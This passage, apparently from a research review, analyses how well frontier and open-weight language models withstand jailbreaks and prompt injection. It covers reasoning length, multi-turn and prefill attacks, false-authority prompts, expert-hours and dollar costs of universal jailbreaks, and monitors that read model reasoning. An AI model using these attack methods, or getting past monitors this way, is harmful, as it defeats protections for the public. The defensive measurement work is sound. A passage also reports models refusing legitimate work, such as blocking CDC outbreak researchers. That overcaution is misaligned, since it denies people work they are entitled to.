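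The success rate of injections in a web page also fell to zero in most settings. But these injections only told the model to print a particular word, so the test was much easier than the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. A stronger attack, which optimised the model's internal representation of the inserted tokens, became less effective on nearly every task when the model reasoned for longer, but it still worked well when the attacker could optimise enough tokens.

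For harmful requests, robustness to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks rose almost steadily as reasoning got longer. Longer reasoning made little difference against the attacking language model that revised its approach, which succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level.

Zaremba and colleagues blame ambiguous rules for this. The attacker often removed any sign of bad intent from a request, so that it no longer clearly broke OpenAI's policy. In one example, a reworded question about plagiarism drew a general description of common methods, which the automatic grader counted as a failure although nothing in it was illegal. The maths results support this explanation, since longer reasoning did help against the same kind of attacker when the rule was clear. However, information that is useful for a crime remains useful even if the policy permits it. Longer reasoning can help a model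 apply a policy, but it can't correct a policy that permits the wrong things.

OpenAI also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. With only 20 successes per level, each average could easily be off by 40%, but the overall trend favours longer reasoning. Roughly doubling the number of attempts attackers need is useful to the defender, but it is much weaker protection than the near-zero success rates in the maths tests.

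Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found prompts that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. Attacks also tended to succeed more often when a model reasoned for much longer than usual at a given setting, perhaps because it was stuck in an unproductive loop.

### Tests on other models

The main pattern also appears in open models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve reasoning models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, forcing each to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed, as in OpenAI's study. The test was static because the injections came from a fixed dataset,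 but extended thinking also helped Claude Opus 4.5 against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker.

When Wu and colleagues counted harmful content in the reasoning as well as in the answer, longer reasoning reduced the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model to prompt injection from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with the same formula as for repeated attempts, because each token is another chance for something harmful to appear. If that chance is one in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. How much a harmful token matters depends on the attacker's goal. A secret key that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, but an injected instruction that the model considers and then rejects may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem if the model can use tools while it reasons.

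Image attacks were harder to defend against. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that in OpenAI's study, the most reasoning tested lowered the success rate of these attacks only from 46% to 39%. The paper proposes that a model must already be fairly robust before extra reasoning can help, because it cannot apply a rule to an input that it misreads. In the paper's tests, an explicit safety instruction made a robustly trained model much harder to attack but did not help an ordinary one. Extra reasoning may therefore work best alongside adversarial training, rather than as a substitute for it.

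### Training a model to reason about written rules

Reasoning for longer helps only if the model knows which rules to apply. OpenAI teaches its reasoning models these rules through deliberative alignment, a method that *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) credits to Guan, Joglekar and colleagues. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety rules, and a grader selects answers whose reasoning applies the rules well. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the selected reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules. Next, the developer trains the model by reinforcement learning with a grader that is given the rules. Constitutional AI also uses written principles to produce training data, but deliberative alignment trains the model to work through the rules each time it answers.

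Guan and colleagues report that the method made models more resistant to jailbreaks and also less likely to refuse harmless requests. A simplified model shows how both can improve. Suppose that the chat model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses any request above a threshold. Harmless requests have scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and disguised harmful requests follow the same curve with its mean moved up to d:

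| Separation d | Harmful requests answered if 5% of harmless ones are refused | Harmless requests refused if 5% of harmful ones are answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 9% | 9% |

For a fixed d, the developer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Better reasoning can increase d, for example by revealing that an alarming-sounding question is harmless or that an innocent-looking story contains a request for a weapon. But some requests are identical whether they come from a security engineer or a criminal. For those, d is zero, and reasoning about the text alone cannot distinguish the two senders.

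### Multi-turn attacks on larger models

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) tested an automated attack on much larger models. The attack, TEMPEST, holds up to six conversations with the target in parallel, changes tactics when the target resists, and abandons conversations that are going badly. Young ran it on ten models with the same 100 harmful goals and up to five turns per conversation. Overall, 83.9% of the attacks succeeded.

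The last column below shows the total number of queries in each attack, including those to the attacking model and the judge, divided by the number of goals reached.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Goals reached | Queries per goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 100% | 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 100% | 9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 | 99% | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 | 99% | 26 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 97% | 43 |
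| Cogito 2.1 | 671 | 96% | 108 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 | 78% | 314 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 | 73% | 333 |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 | 55% | 238 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,000 | 42% | 206 |

Young found no significant correlation between model size and attack success (−0.12) and concluded that size does not predict robustness. Ten models are too few to establish this, because the data are also consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.55. The models also come from eight developers with different safety training. Still, the table shows that a very large model is not necessarily hard to jailbreak, since Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, took fewer queries per goal than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

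The biggest difference is between Kimi K2, which failed on 97% of goals, and its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, which failed on 42%. Some of this improvement may come from further training, because the developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate model that had been trained further. Young treats the two models as identical except for reasoning. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee safety, since Cogito 2.1, which Young lists as a reasoning model, failed on 96% of goals. Young also notes that attacks aimed at a model's visible reasoning have sharply reduced refusals in other studies.

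The ranking changes when models are compared by queries per successful attack. TEMPEST succeeded on the fewest goals against Kimi K2 Thinking, but it needed more queries per success against both of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models. It made about a third as many queries in total against Kimi K2 Thinking as against either GPT-OSS model, so a more persistent search might have reached more goals. DeepSeek V3.1 served as both attacker and main judge, and it flagged somewhat more answers as harmful than an independent filter did. The success rates may therefore be several points too high, but this is much too small to explain the 55-point difference between the two Kimi models.

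### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Many researchers have expected attackers to keep winning. Zaremba and colleagues quote a 2024 talk in which Nicholas Carlini, who later helped break the twelve published defences, said of the field, "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now also improve attack algorithms, which reduces the effort needed to develop new attacks.

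Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and co-wrote the study by Howe and colleagues, argued for years that attackers had the advantage. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he had changed his mind about one problem, stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns. For that problem, he said, "it seems like it's defense dominant with the right technologies".

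His main reason is that this kind of attack is much harder than fooling an image classifier. Invisible noise can flip a classifier's single decision. A model that helps with a weapon has to understand the harmful goal and keep working towards it for thousands of tokens, while the developer's monitors read both its reasoning and its answers. Gleave says that FAR.AI can usually jailbreak a model but finds it very hard to stop the model from mentioning the harm in its reasoning. His first choice of safeguard would be a monitor that reads this reasoning, and his second would be training the model to reason about whether to refuse.

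Even a weak monitor could be effective over a long answer. Suppose it checks 50 passages and has a 90% chance of missing the harm in each. If the misses are independent, the whole answer has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of getting through. But an attacker who can make 200 independent attempts would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Misses are also unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that works on one passage will probably work on the next. Gleave accepts that different safeguards tend to fail together, and prefers a few strong ones to many weak ones.

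Defenders can also make repeated attempts more expensive. Gleave considers account bans weak at present because attackers can easily buy new accounts, and suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500, which a banned user would lose. If the UK AI Security Institute's attack drew one ban per 10,000 queries, as assumed earlier, the attacker would lose 66 deposits, adding $33,000 to a query bill of $330. The developer may also notice and block a jailbreak that an attacker uses widely.

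Gleave's optimism is compatible with the slopes in his earlier study. That study, by Howe and colleagues, measured one classifier against an attacker with full access to its weights, whereas Gleave is describing a company that keeps its weights secret, combines several safeguards and monitors its users. He is much less hopeful about open-weight models, which FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak. His main argument also applies poorly to prompt injection, where an attacker may need the model to take only one wrong action, such as forwarding an email, rather than give a long and consistent answer.

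Gleave thinks dual-use knowledge is the harder problem. In biology, a developer can refuse a wide range of requests and annoy relatively few customers. He says Claude Fable 5 treated even his question about how sake ferments as a biology risk. In cybersecurity, the same approach would block much of the work that companies pay for, and it can also hurt defenders. After an OpenAI test agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, investigators had to use an open-weight model to analyse the attack because closed models refused to help. Gleave thinks that a record of each account's behaviour could help distinguish legitimate users from criminals, but that some abuse will get through.

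He also believes that a determined expert with enough time can still find a universal jailbreak in any current model. As models become more capable, a working jailbreak will be worth more and attackers will invest more in finding one, so protection that deters them now may not be enough later.

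## Expert hours needed to break successive models

Gleave's view that a determined expert can still break any current model does not specify how long that would take. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has timed its own staff at this task, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives several of the results. Davies (2025), whose team carries out the attacks, describes the work in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month.

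### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak. They count a search as successful if the jailbreak reliably gets prohibited answers that are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The score is the expert time the search took.

The best-known comparison concerns biological misuse and two leading models, one released six months after the other:

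| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Attack | publicly known | new and complex |
| Success rate of the attack | 98% | 89% |

An attacker with a full working day would have found the later model only slightly safer, since the success rate fell by nine percentage points. An attacker who gave up after an hour would have broken the earlier model but, on this evidence, not the later one, which took about forty times as much effort to break. As in the many-attempt example at the start, the size of the improvement depends almost entirely on whether we measure success rate or effort.

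AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

### Capability or targeted work

AISI attributes the gain to extra layers of protection. Companies had added safety training, such as deliberative alignment, and real-time filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which AISI helped test. They had also put more work into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly.

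AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's general capability and its robustness, although Davies recalls a common belief that smarter models would understand the situation well enough to refuse. To test this belief, AISI took a selection of attacks from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan and compared each model's average resistance to them with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat more robust, but GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies contrasts this small effect with the fortyfold rise in expert time.

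That contrast is rough, because the competition measured success rates and the other test measured hours. The models also came from companies that had done very different amounts of safety work, which could hide some of the effect of capability. Still, greater capability might plausibly not make a model harder to break. AISI notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or encoding that its filter cannot. This is a practical version of the mismatch in computing power that Ball and colleagues studied.

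AISI concluded from its experience testing safeguards that their strength depends mostly on effort and resources. It did not publish what each company spent, so nobody can use its data to calculate how many hours of protection a given investment provides.

### Where models remained easy to break

Three further comparisons show how uneven the progress was. AISI gives these expert times for a universal jailbreak:

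| What differed | Less protected | Better protected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, on the same model | Non-biological requests: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours | 30 |
| Developer, for biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Access to the model | Open-weight: 20 minutes | Closed: 5 hours | 15 |

The first row is the best evidence that targeted work matters. Both times come from one model, so a difference in general capability cannot explain the thirtyfold gap between them. But AISI points out that a developer can block requests more freely in an area with few harmless uses. Some of the gap may therefore come from one subject being easier to protect, rather than from the amount of work the company did.

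Protection was inconsistent even within a single subject. Some malicious requests got a direct answer without a jailbreak, which is also a failure of average-case safety.

Davies thinks this unevenness explains why public reports on jailbreaking seem to contradict one another. A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse even when people post toxic output from the same model on social media soon after its release.

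The second row compares two recent models from different developers. According to AISI, basic, widely available jailbreaks broke some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It attributes most of these differences to how much work a company has put into its defences and which of its models it chooses to protect.

Open-weight models have a more basic problem, which is that anyone with the weights can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off the filters. The developer cannot repair a copy that someone else is running. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models, with little loss of other abilities, but that further training might restore the dangerous ability.

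The weak safeguards on open models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models matter. In 2026, AISI found that two leading open models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once an open model has caught up, an attacker no longer needs to spend hours breaking the closed one. AISI accepts that safeguards will not prevent all misuse, but values the delay because it gives defenders time to use the new capability themselves and prepare for its misuse.

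### How far to trust the hours

Davies calls the time to break a model "a pretty rough metric", and there are several reasons to agree.

The fortyfold figure rests on one search per model, and search times vary a great deal by luck. Suppose that the testers have the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute. If two models are equally hard to break, then:

chance that the second takes at least r times as long as the first = 1 / (1 + r)

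Seven hours is 42 times ten minutes. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only 2.3% of the time, so it is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The evidence for the tenfold difference between developers is weaker, since chance alone would produce one at least that large in the same direction 9% of the time.

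AISI also presented the two models as an example of progress in "certain" systems, and did not name them. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the rise as one "between model generations". Readers could take that to mean a general trend or two versions of one company's model, but AISI's figures don't establish either.

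The testers broke the earlier model in ten minutes by finding and applying a publicly known attack, so that time excludes the work of inventing it. For the later model, they had to develop their own attack. A model's score can therefore depend on which attacks are public when it is tested.

Improvement among the testers, by contrast, makes the increase in hours understate how much harder the later model is to break. Davies says that whenever defenders made progress, the team responded with more sophisticated attacks. OpenAI notes that the outside specialists it hires carry knowledge and techniques from one model to the next. If AISI's testers had become twice as fast in those six months, a tester with the earlier level of skill would have found the later model about 80 times as hard to break. Automation further complicates the comparison, because an automated attack like the one AISI used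 against Anthropic's filters might take very little expert time to run again.

Real attackers also work under harder conditions than testers. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off some protections and enforcement during testing. A criminal would have none of this help and could lose accounts. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also warns that a high compliance rate may not indicate real risk, because the rate does not measure whether a novice could use the answers.

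Seven hours is still less than one working day for a skilled person, which is a small obstacle for a well-funded group. Converting the hours into money would require assumptions about wages, computing costs and access. Some testers now estimate dollar costs directly.

### Results from 2026

AISI intends to publish the *Trends Report* regularly, but its website listed no second edition as of late October 2026. The closest later figures come from its tests of OpenAI's models and concern cybersecurity instead of biology.

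In April 2026, OpenAI reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final set worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error.

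OpenAI put far more computing power into testing the next model, GPT-5.6, using over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak hardly impaired the model, which solved 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks with it and 83.6% without it. With the early safeguards running, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0% of the tasks, and after further repairs, none.

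AISI's experts still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing reported at the July launch, often within hours. These attacks also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, unlike the disguises that had made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions. OpenAI worked to block each reported method, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

The testers again had unusual access. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and they learned immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. Another team, FAR.AI, used different methods and got a different result the same month. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the team's tests.

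These results give no sign that expert time kept rising fortyfold every six months. At that rate, seven hours would have become about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, after one more half-year. But the results do not show that progress stopped, because the subject changed from biology to cybersecurity, which is harder to filter. OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of a difficult set of cyber cases, compared with 94.8% of a biological set. Six hours would be a large improvement if cyber requests were among those that once took AISI ten minutes, but we can't tell, because AISI did not specify which non-biological requests it had used. An improvement would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after February 2026, when it first classed a model as highly capable in that area.

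Later in 2026, OpenAI's own tests showed a much larger change in the models themselves. The table gives the share of prompts that each model handled safely without the production filters. The last row instead gives the share of harmless requests that each model did not refuse. The standard prompts mix synthetic, real and red-team requests.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
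| Standard prompts, severe biological harm | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Fixed jailbreaks, severe biological harm | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Fixed jailbreaks, cybersecurity | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | 98.9% | 96.4% | 97.8% |

For severe biological harm, the gap between results on standard prompts and on fixed jailbreaks shrank from 84 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol to less than two in GPT-6 Astra. The refusal rate for harmless biology requests doubled, but only from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI credits Astra's gain on the cyber jailbreaks to new training techniques for robustness, whereas it had improved GPT-5.6 mainly through classifiers and automated red-teaming.

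GPT-6 Sol helps separate the effect of this training from that of general capability. OpenAI found no clear improvement in cyber capability over GPT-5.6 Sol, and says GPT-6 Sol was trained with the same types of data and training as Astra. Yet GPT-6 Sol resisted about eight times as many of the severe biological jailbreaks as GPT-5.6 Sol, and a third more of the cyber jailbreaks. This is a cleaner comparison than the competition provided, and it supports AISI's view that targeted work matters more than capability.

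However, the jailbreaks in the table were fixed in advance, and several of the twelve published defences also did well on static tests before adaptive attacks broke them. OpenAI reports that the GPT-6 models improved against multi-turn attacks too, but neither test measures how long an expert would need to find a new universal jailbreak.

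## Public tests of frontier models in 2026

OpenAI's own tests suggest that a developer can nearly close the gap between a model's safety on plain requests and its safety against a fixed set of jailbreaks. FAR.AI, an outside tester, found a much wider gap in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The model gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests, but up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer for it, using the same short text every time. If a direct request had an independent 0.3% chance of success on each try, someone would need to repeat it about 1,700 times to have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

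In this attack, the user writes the first few words of the model's answer, and refusal depends mostly on those words. A company that runs a model on its own servers can forbid users to write them. But Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so it cannot control what people do with their copies.

A low rate on direct requests is also weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent. NIST, the US standards agency, published a joint UK–US test in which the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits in agentic tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities before releasing it. The model is still very capable. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Anthropic's June model on three new cyber ranges,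 which are simulated networks for testing attacks.

FAR.AI had found a similar gap in May in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that it blocked every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Three attacks then succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain:

| Type of attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
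|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak already public | 100% | 15 minutes | User's prompt |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | User's prompt and system message |
| Prefilled opening of the answer | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the answer |

The attack that required the least time and access worked best. Someone had posted it on social media for use against the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro unchanged. The 15 minutes, like the ten minutes in AISI's result, don't include the time spent inventing the attack. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

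FAR.AI ran these attacks through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have blocked a jailbreak that was already circulating.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI then compared four closed models on the same attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 harmful goals for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the report that accompanied FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, with 72 goals in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals are technical requests that would be harmful whoever asked, each reviewed by two experts. The other half state a harmful purpose in plainer language.

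The attacks came from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some disguise the request as another kind of task, some add a persona or a false authority, some encode or translate the text, and some ask a follow-up question. The blocks can be combined in over 100 million ways. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together, all of them static attacks.

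Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the team narrowed them down in three stages:

1. It tried each attack on eight goals per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 other goals in the same domain and again required success on half.
3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 goals, and called an attack universal in that domain if it succeeded on at least 75%.

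The early stages probably eliminated few effective attacks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

An appendix gives average-case results from sending all 360 goals without a jailbreak. Each goal was tried ten times and counted as answered if any try produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Direct requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
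|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same score on direct requests, yet 46% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks against Gemini and none were against GPT-5.6 Sol. Average-case testing alone would have made the two models look equally safe. Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI, was the weakest on both measures, but it answered only 4% of the direct requests. All 15 requests it answered came from the technical half of the goals, where the request doesn't mention a harmful purpose.

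The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had found. Across the ten domain-model combinations for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert did better by concentrating on a few effective building blocks. FAR.AI also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two most robust models, and found no universal jailbreak for them either.

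Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They cite recent research in which jailbroken frontier models kept their capabilities, and argue that lost accuracy could not explain differences this large.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

The leaderboard's headline figure for each model is the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI divided its spending on random attacks against the model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

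An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and may want to be sure it is reliable before using it. The report's appendix therefore gives a second estimate, for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and confirms the survivors on 103 requests in total. The expected cost is:

c × (8 + 95s) × (n / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, n is the number of candidates, s is the share that pass the first check, and W is the number expected to pass both. R raises the cost when the successful candidates are near-copies of one another. The first check saves a lot of money because, if 10% of candidates pass it, the attacker needs an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103.

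By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. Excluding biology, cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average ($24) and its most expensive by the second method ($206). This could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on one idea or barely reached 75%, since the second method discounts both.

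For models where no universal jailbreak was found, FAR.AI gives a lower bound on cost of about $14,200. The bound uses a statistical rule of thumb. If none of n random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in n attacks of that kind would work, because (1 − 3/n)^n is about 5%. After 1,000 failures, an attacker should therefore expect to test at least 333 attacks to find one that works. Against Grok 4.5, where 63 in 1,000 attacks worked, the expected number is 16.

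Random search therefore supports a difference of at least 21-fold in the number of attacks needed. The expert's attacks suggest a larger difference of roughly 130-fold, since about three in four were universal against Grok, while 500 failed attacks against Claude Fable 5 imply a rate below one in 167. This second estimate is only a rough guide because the expert's attacks were hand-picked, not randomly sampled.

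FAR.AI claims that costs differ by more than a hundredfold, but this compares $58 with $14,200, and the two figures come from different methods. Under the method behind the $14,200 figure, Grok's median cost is $164 and the ratio is at least 87.

The $14,200 figure needs some caution because FAR.AI reports the same amount wherever it found no universal jailbreak, including in biology for Grok and Gemini, even though the models' prices differ. By the rule of thumb, the bound should be about a third of what the testers spent on failed attacks. Judging by the counts, they spent about $3,700 on random attacks against Grok across all five domains, so $14,200 looks too high for Grok's biology alone, although the cost of confirming candidates would add to the total.

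These estimates cover fees for using the model but leave out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit and any accounts lost to bans. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore presents the dollar figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not as a market price.

### Strong protection in biology, weak protection elsewhere

Even the two weaker models had no universal jailbreak in biology. An appendix on direct requests suggests why. This table shows the share of those requests that each provider blocked before the model produced anything, which I averaged over the two halves of the goals, and the cost of a universal jailbreak by the second method.

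| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 90% | 99% | none found | 82% | none found |
| Chemical | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Google and SpaceXAI blocked most direct requests in biology, the domain where their models resisted jailbreaking, and few in most other domains. A partial filter seems to have helped little, since SpaceXAI blocked 39% of chemical requests and chemistry was still the easiest domain in which to jailbreak Grok by this method. Other defences can also work, as GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreak in chemistry even though OpenAI blocked only about 1% of requests there in advance. Anthropic blocked every direct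 request to Claude Fable 5 in all five domains.

Grok's protection is similarly uneven, as SpaceXAI evidently improved it against biological misuse but not in the other four domains. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other domains, they included about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more against Grok 4.5 overall.

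The automatic judge makes the biology result less certain than it looks. FAR.AI had people label 600 answers and found that the judge wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. It missed a third of the harmful answers in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did reach 75%, but some biology attacks that should have counted as universal may still have fallen short. This is less of a problem in cyber, where the judge missed only 11% of harmful answers.

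### The Minimal Standard and its price

FAR.AI used the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered static jailbreak of these types can reliably get harmful help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues say that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it lacks defences that other companies already use. They recommend several layers of defence, including monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity, separate filters for inputs and outputs, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions.

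FAR.AI attributes the strength of the two best systems to more than a year of work on such layers. This supports AISI's view that robustness depends mainly on effort, though FAR.AI did not measure how much effort any company put in.

The standard does not measure over-refusal. None of the 360 goals is a harmless request, so a model that refused everything would rank first. This matters especially for Claude Fable 5, which refuses a lot of legitimate work. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude also blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Other developers might be able to match Anthropic's robustness with publicly described methods, but they would have to decide how many such refusals to accept.

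FAR.AI argues that the model with the weakest safeguards matters most, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. If that is right, spending more on Claude Fable 5's safeguards does little to stop someone who can jailbreak Grok 4.5 for $58, or DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a public jailbreak. The argument holds only if the less protected model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose.

### Adaptive attacks and longer conversations

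The leaderboard's main limitation is that it excludes attacks that search for a way past a particular model. Timm and colleagues left these out because a separate search for each model and goal would have cost far more. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress.

UK AISI's automated search beat Anthropic's earlier filters for about $330 in queries, a small fraction of the $14,200 lower bound for static attacks on Claude Fable 5. This result does not establish the cost of breaking Fable 5, but it shows that a lower bound for static attacks need not hold for adaptive ones. AISI's experts also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, whereas FAR.AI's static attacks found none.

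The networking company Cisco tested longer conversations. According to Constantin, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. This is consistent with FAR.AI's results, because 88% was the highest rate among the models, and getting some information in one conversation is a much lower standard than getting detailed answers to 54 of 72 requests.

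Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report on 15 models, recommends that developers publish attack success rates for each family of strategies and have people review any model whose rates differ by more than 15 percentage points between two ways of testing. If the two tests were a direct request and a fixed attack, Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap would be more than six times that threshold.

### Gray Swan's public competition

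Competitions allow thousands of people to adapt their attacks as they go. Gray Swan, whose prompt injection tests Anthropic uses, relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, gives the results of a competition held from 16 to 27 November. The 4,508 participants did not know which model they were attacking. They made about 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded.

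Attacks succeeded against all 24 models in the ranking, at rates from 0.3% of attempts for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These rates count each message to the model as an attempt. If someone uses nine messages to prepare an attack and succeeds with the tenth, the success rate for that conversation is 10%. The chance that a conversation includes a successful attack is therefore higher than the published rate where people used several messages.

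Attackers also differed widely, which the average doesn't show. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If everyone had sent that many, with an independent 2.8% chance of success per message, practically all of them would have succeeded. Either most people sent far fewer messages than the average or a minority were much more skilled, and probably both. The 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra is therefore an average over messages from a mixed group, and the best participants may have done considerably better.

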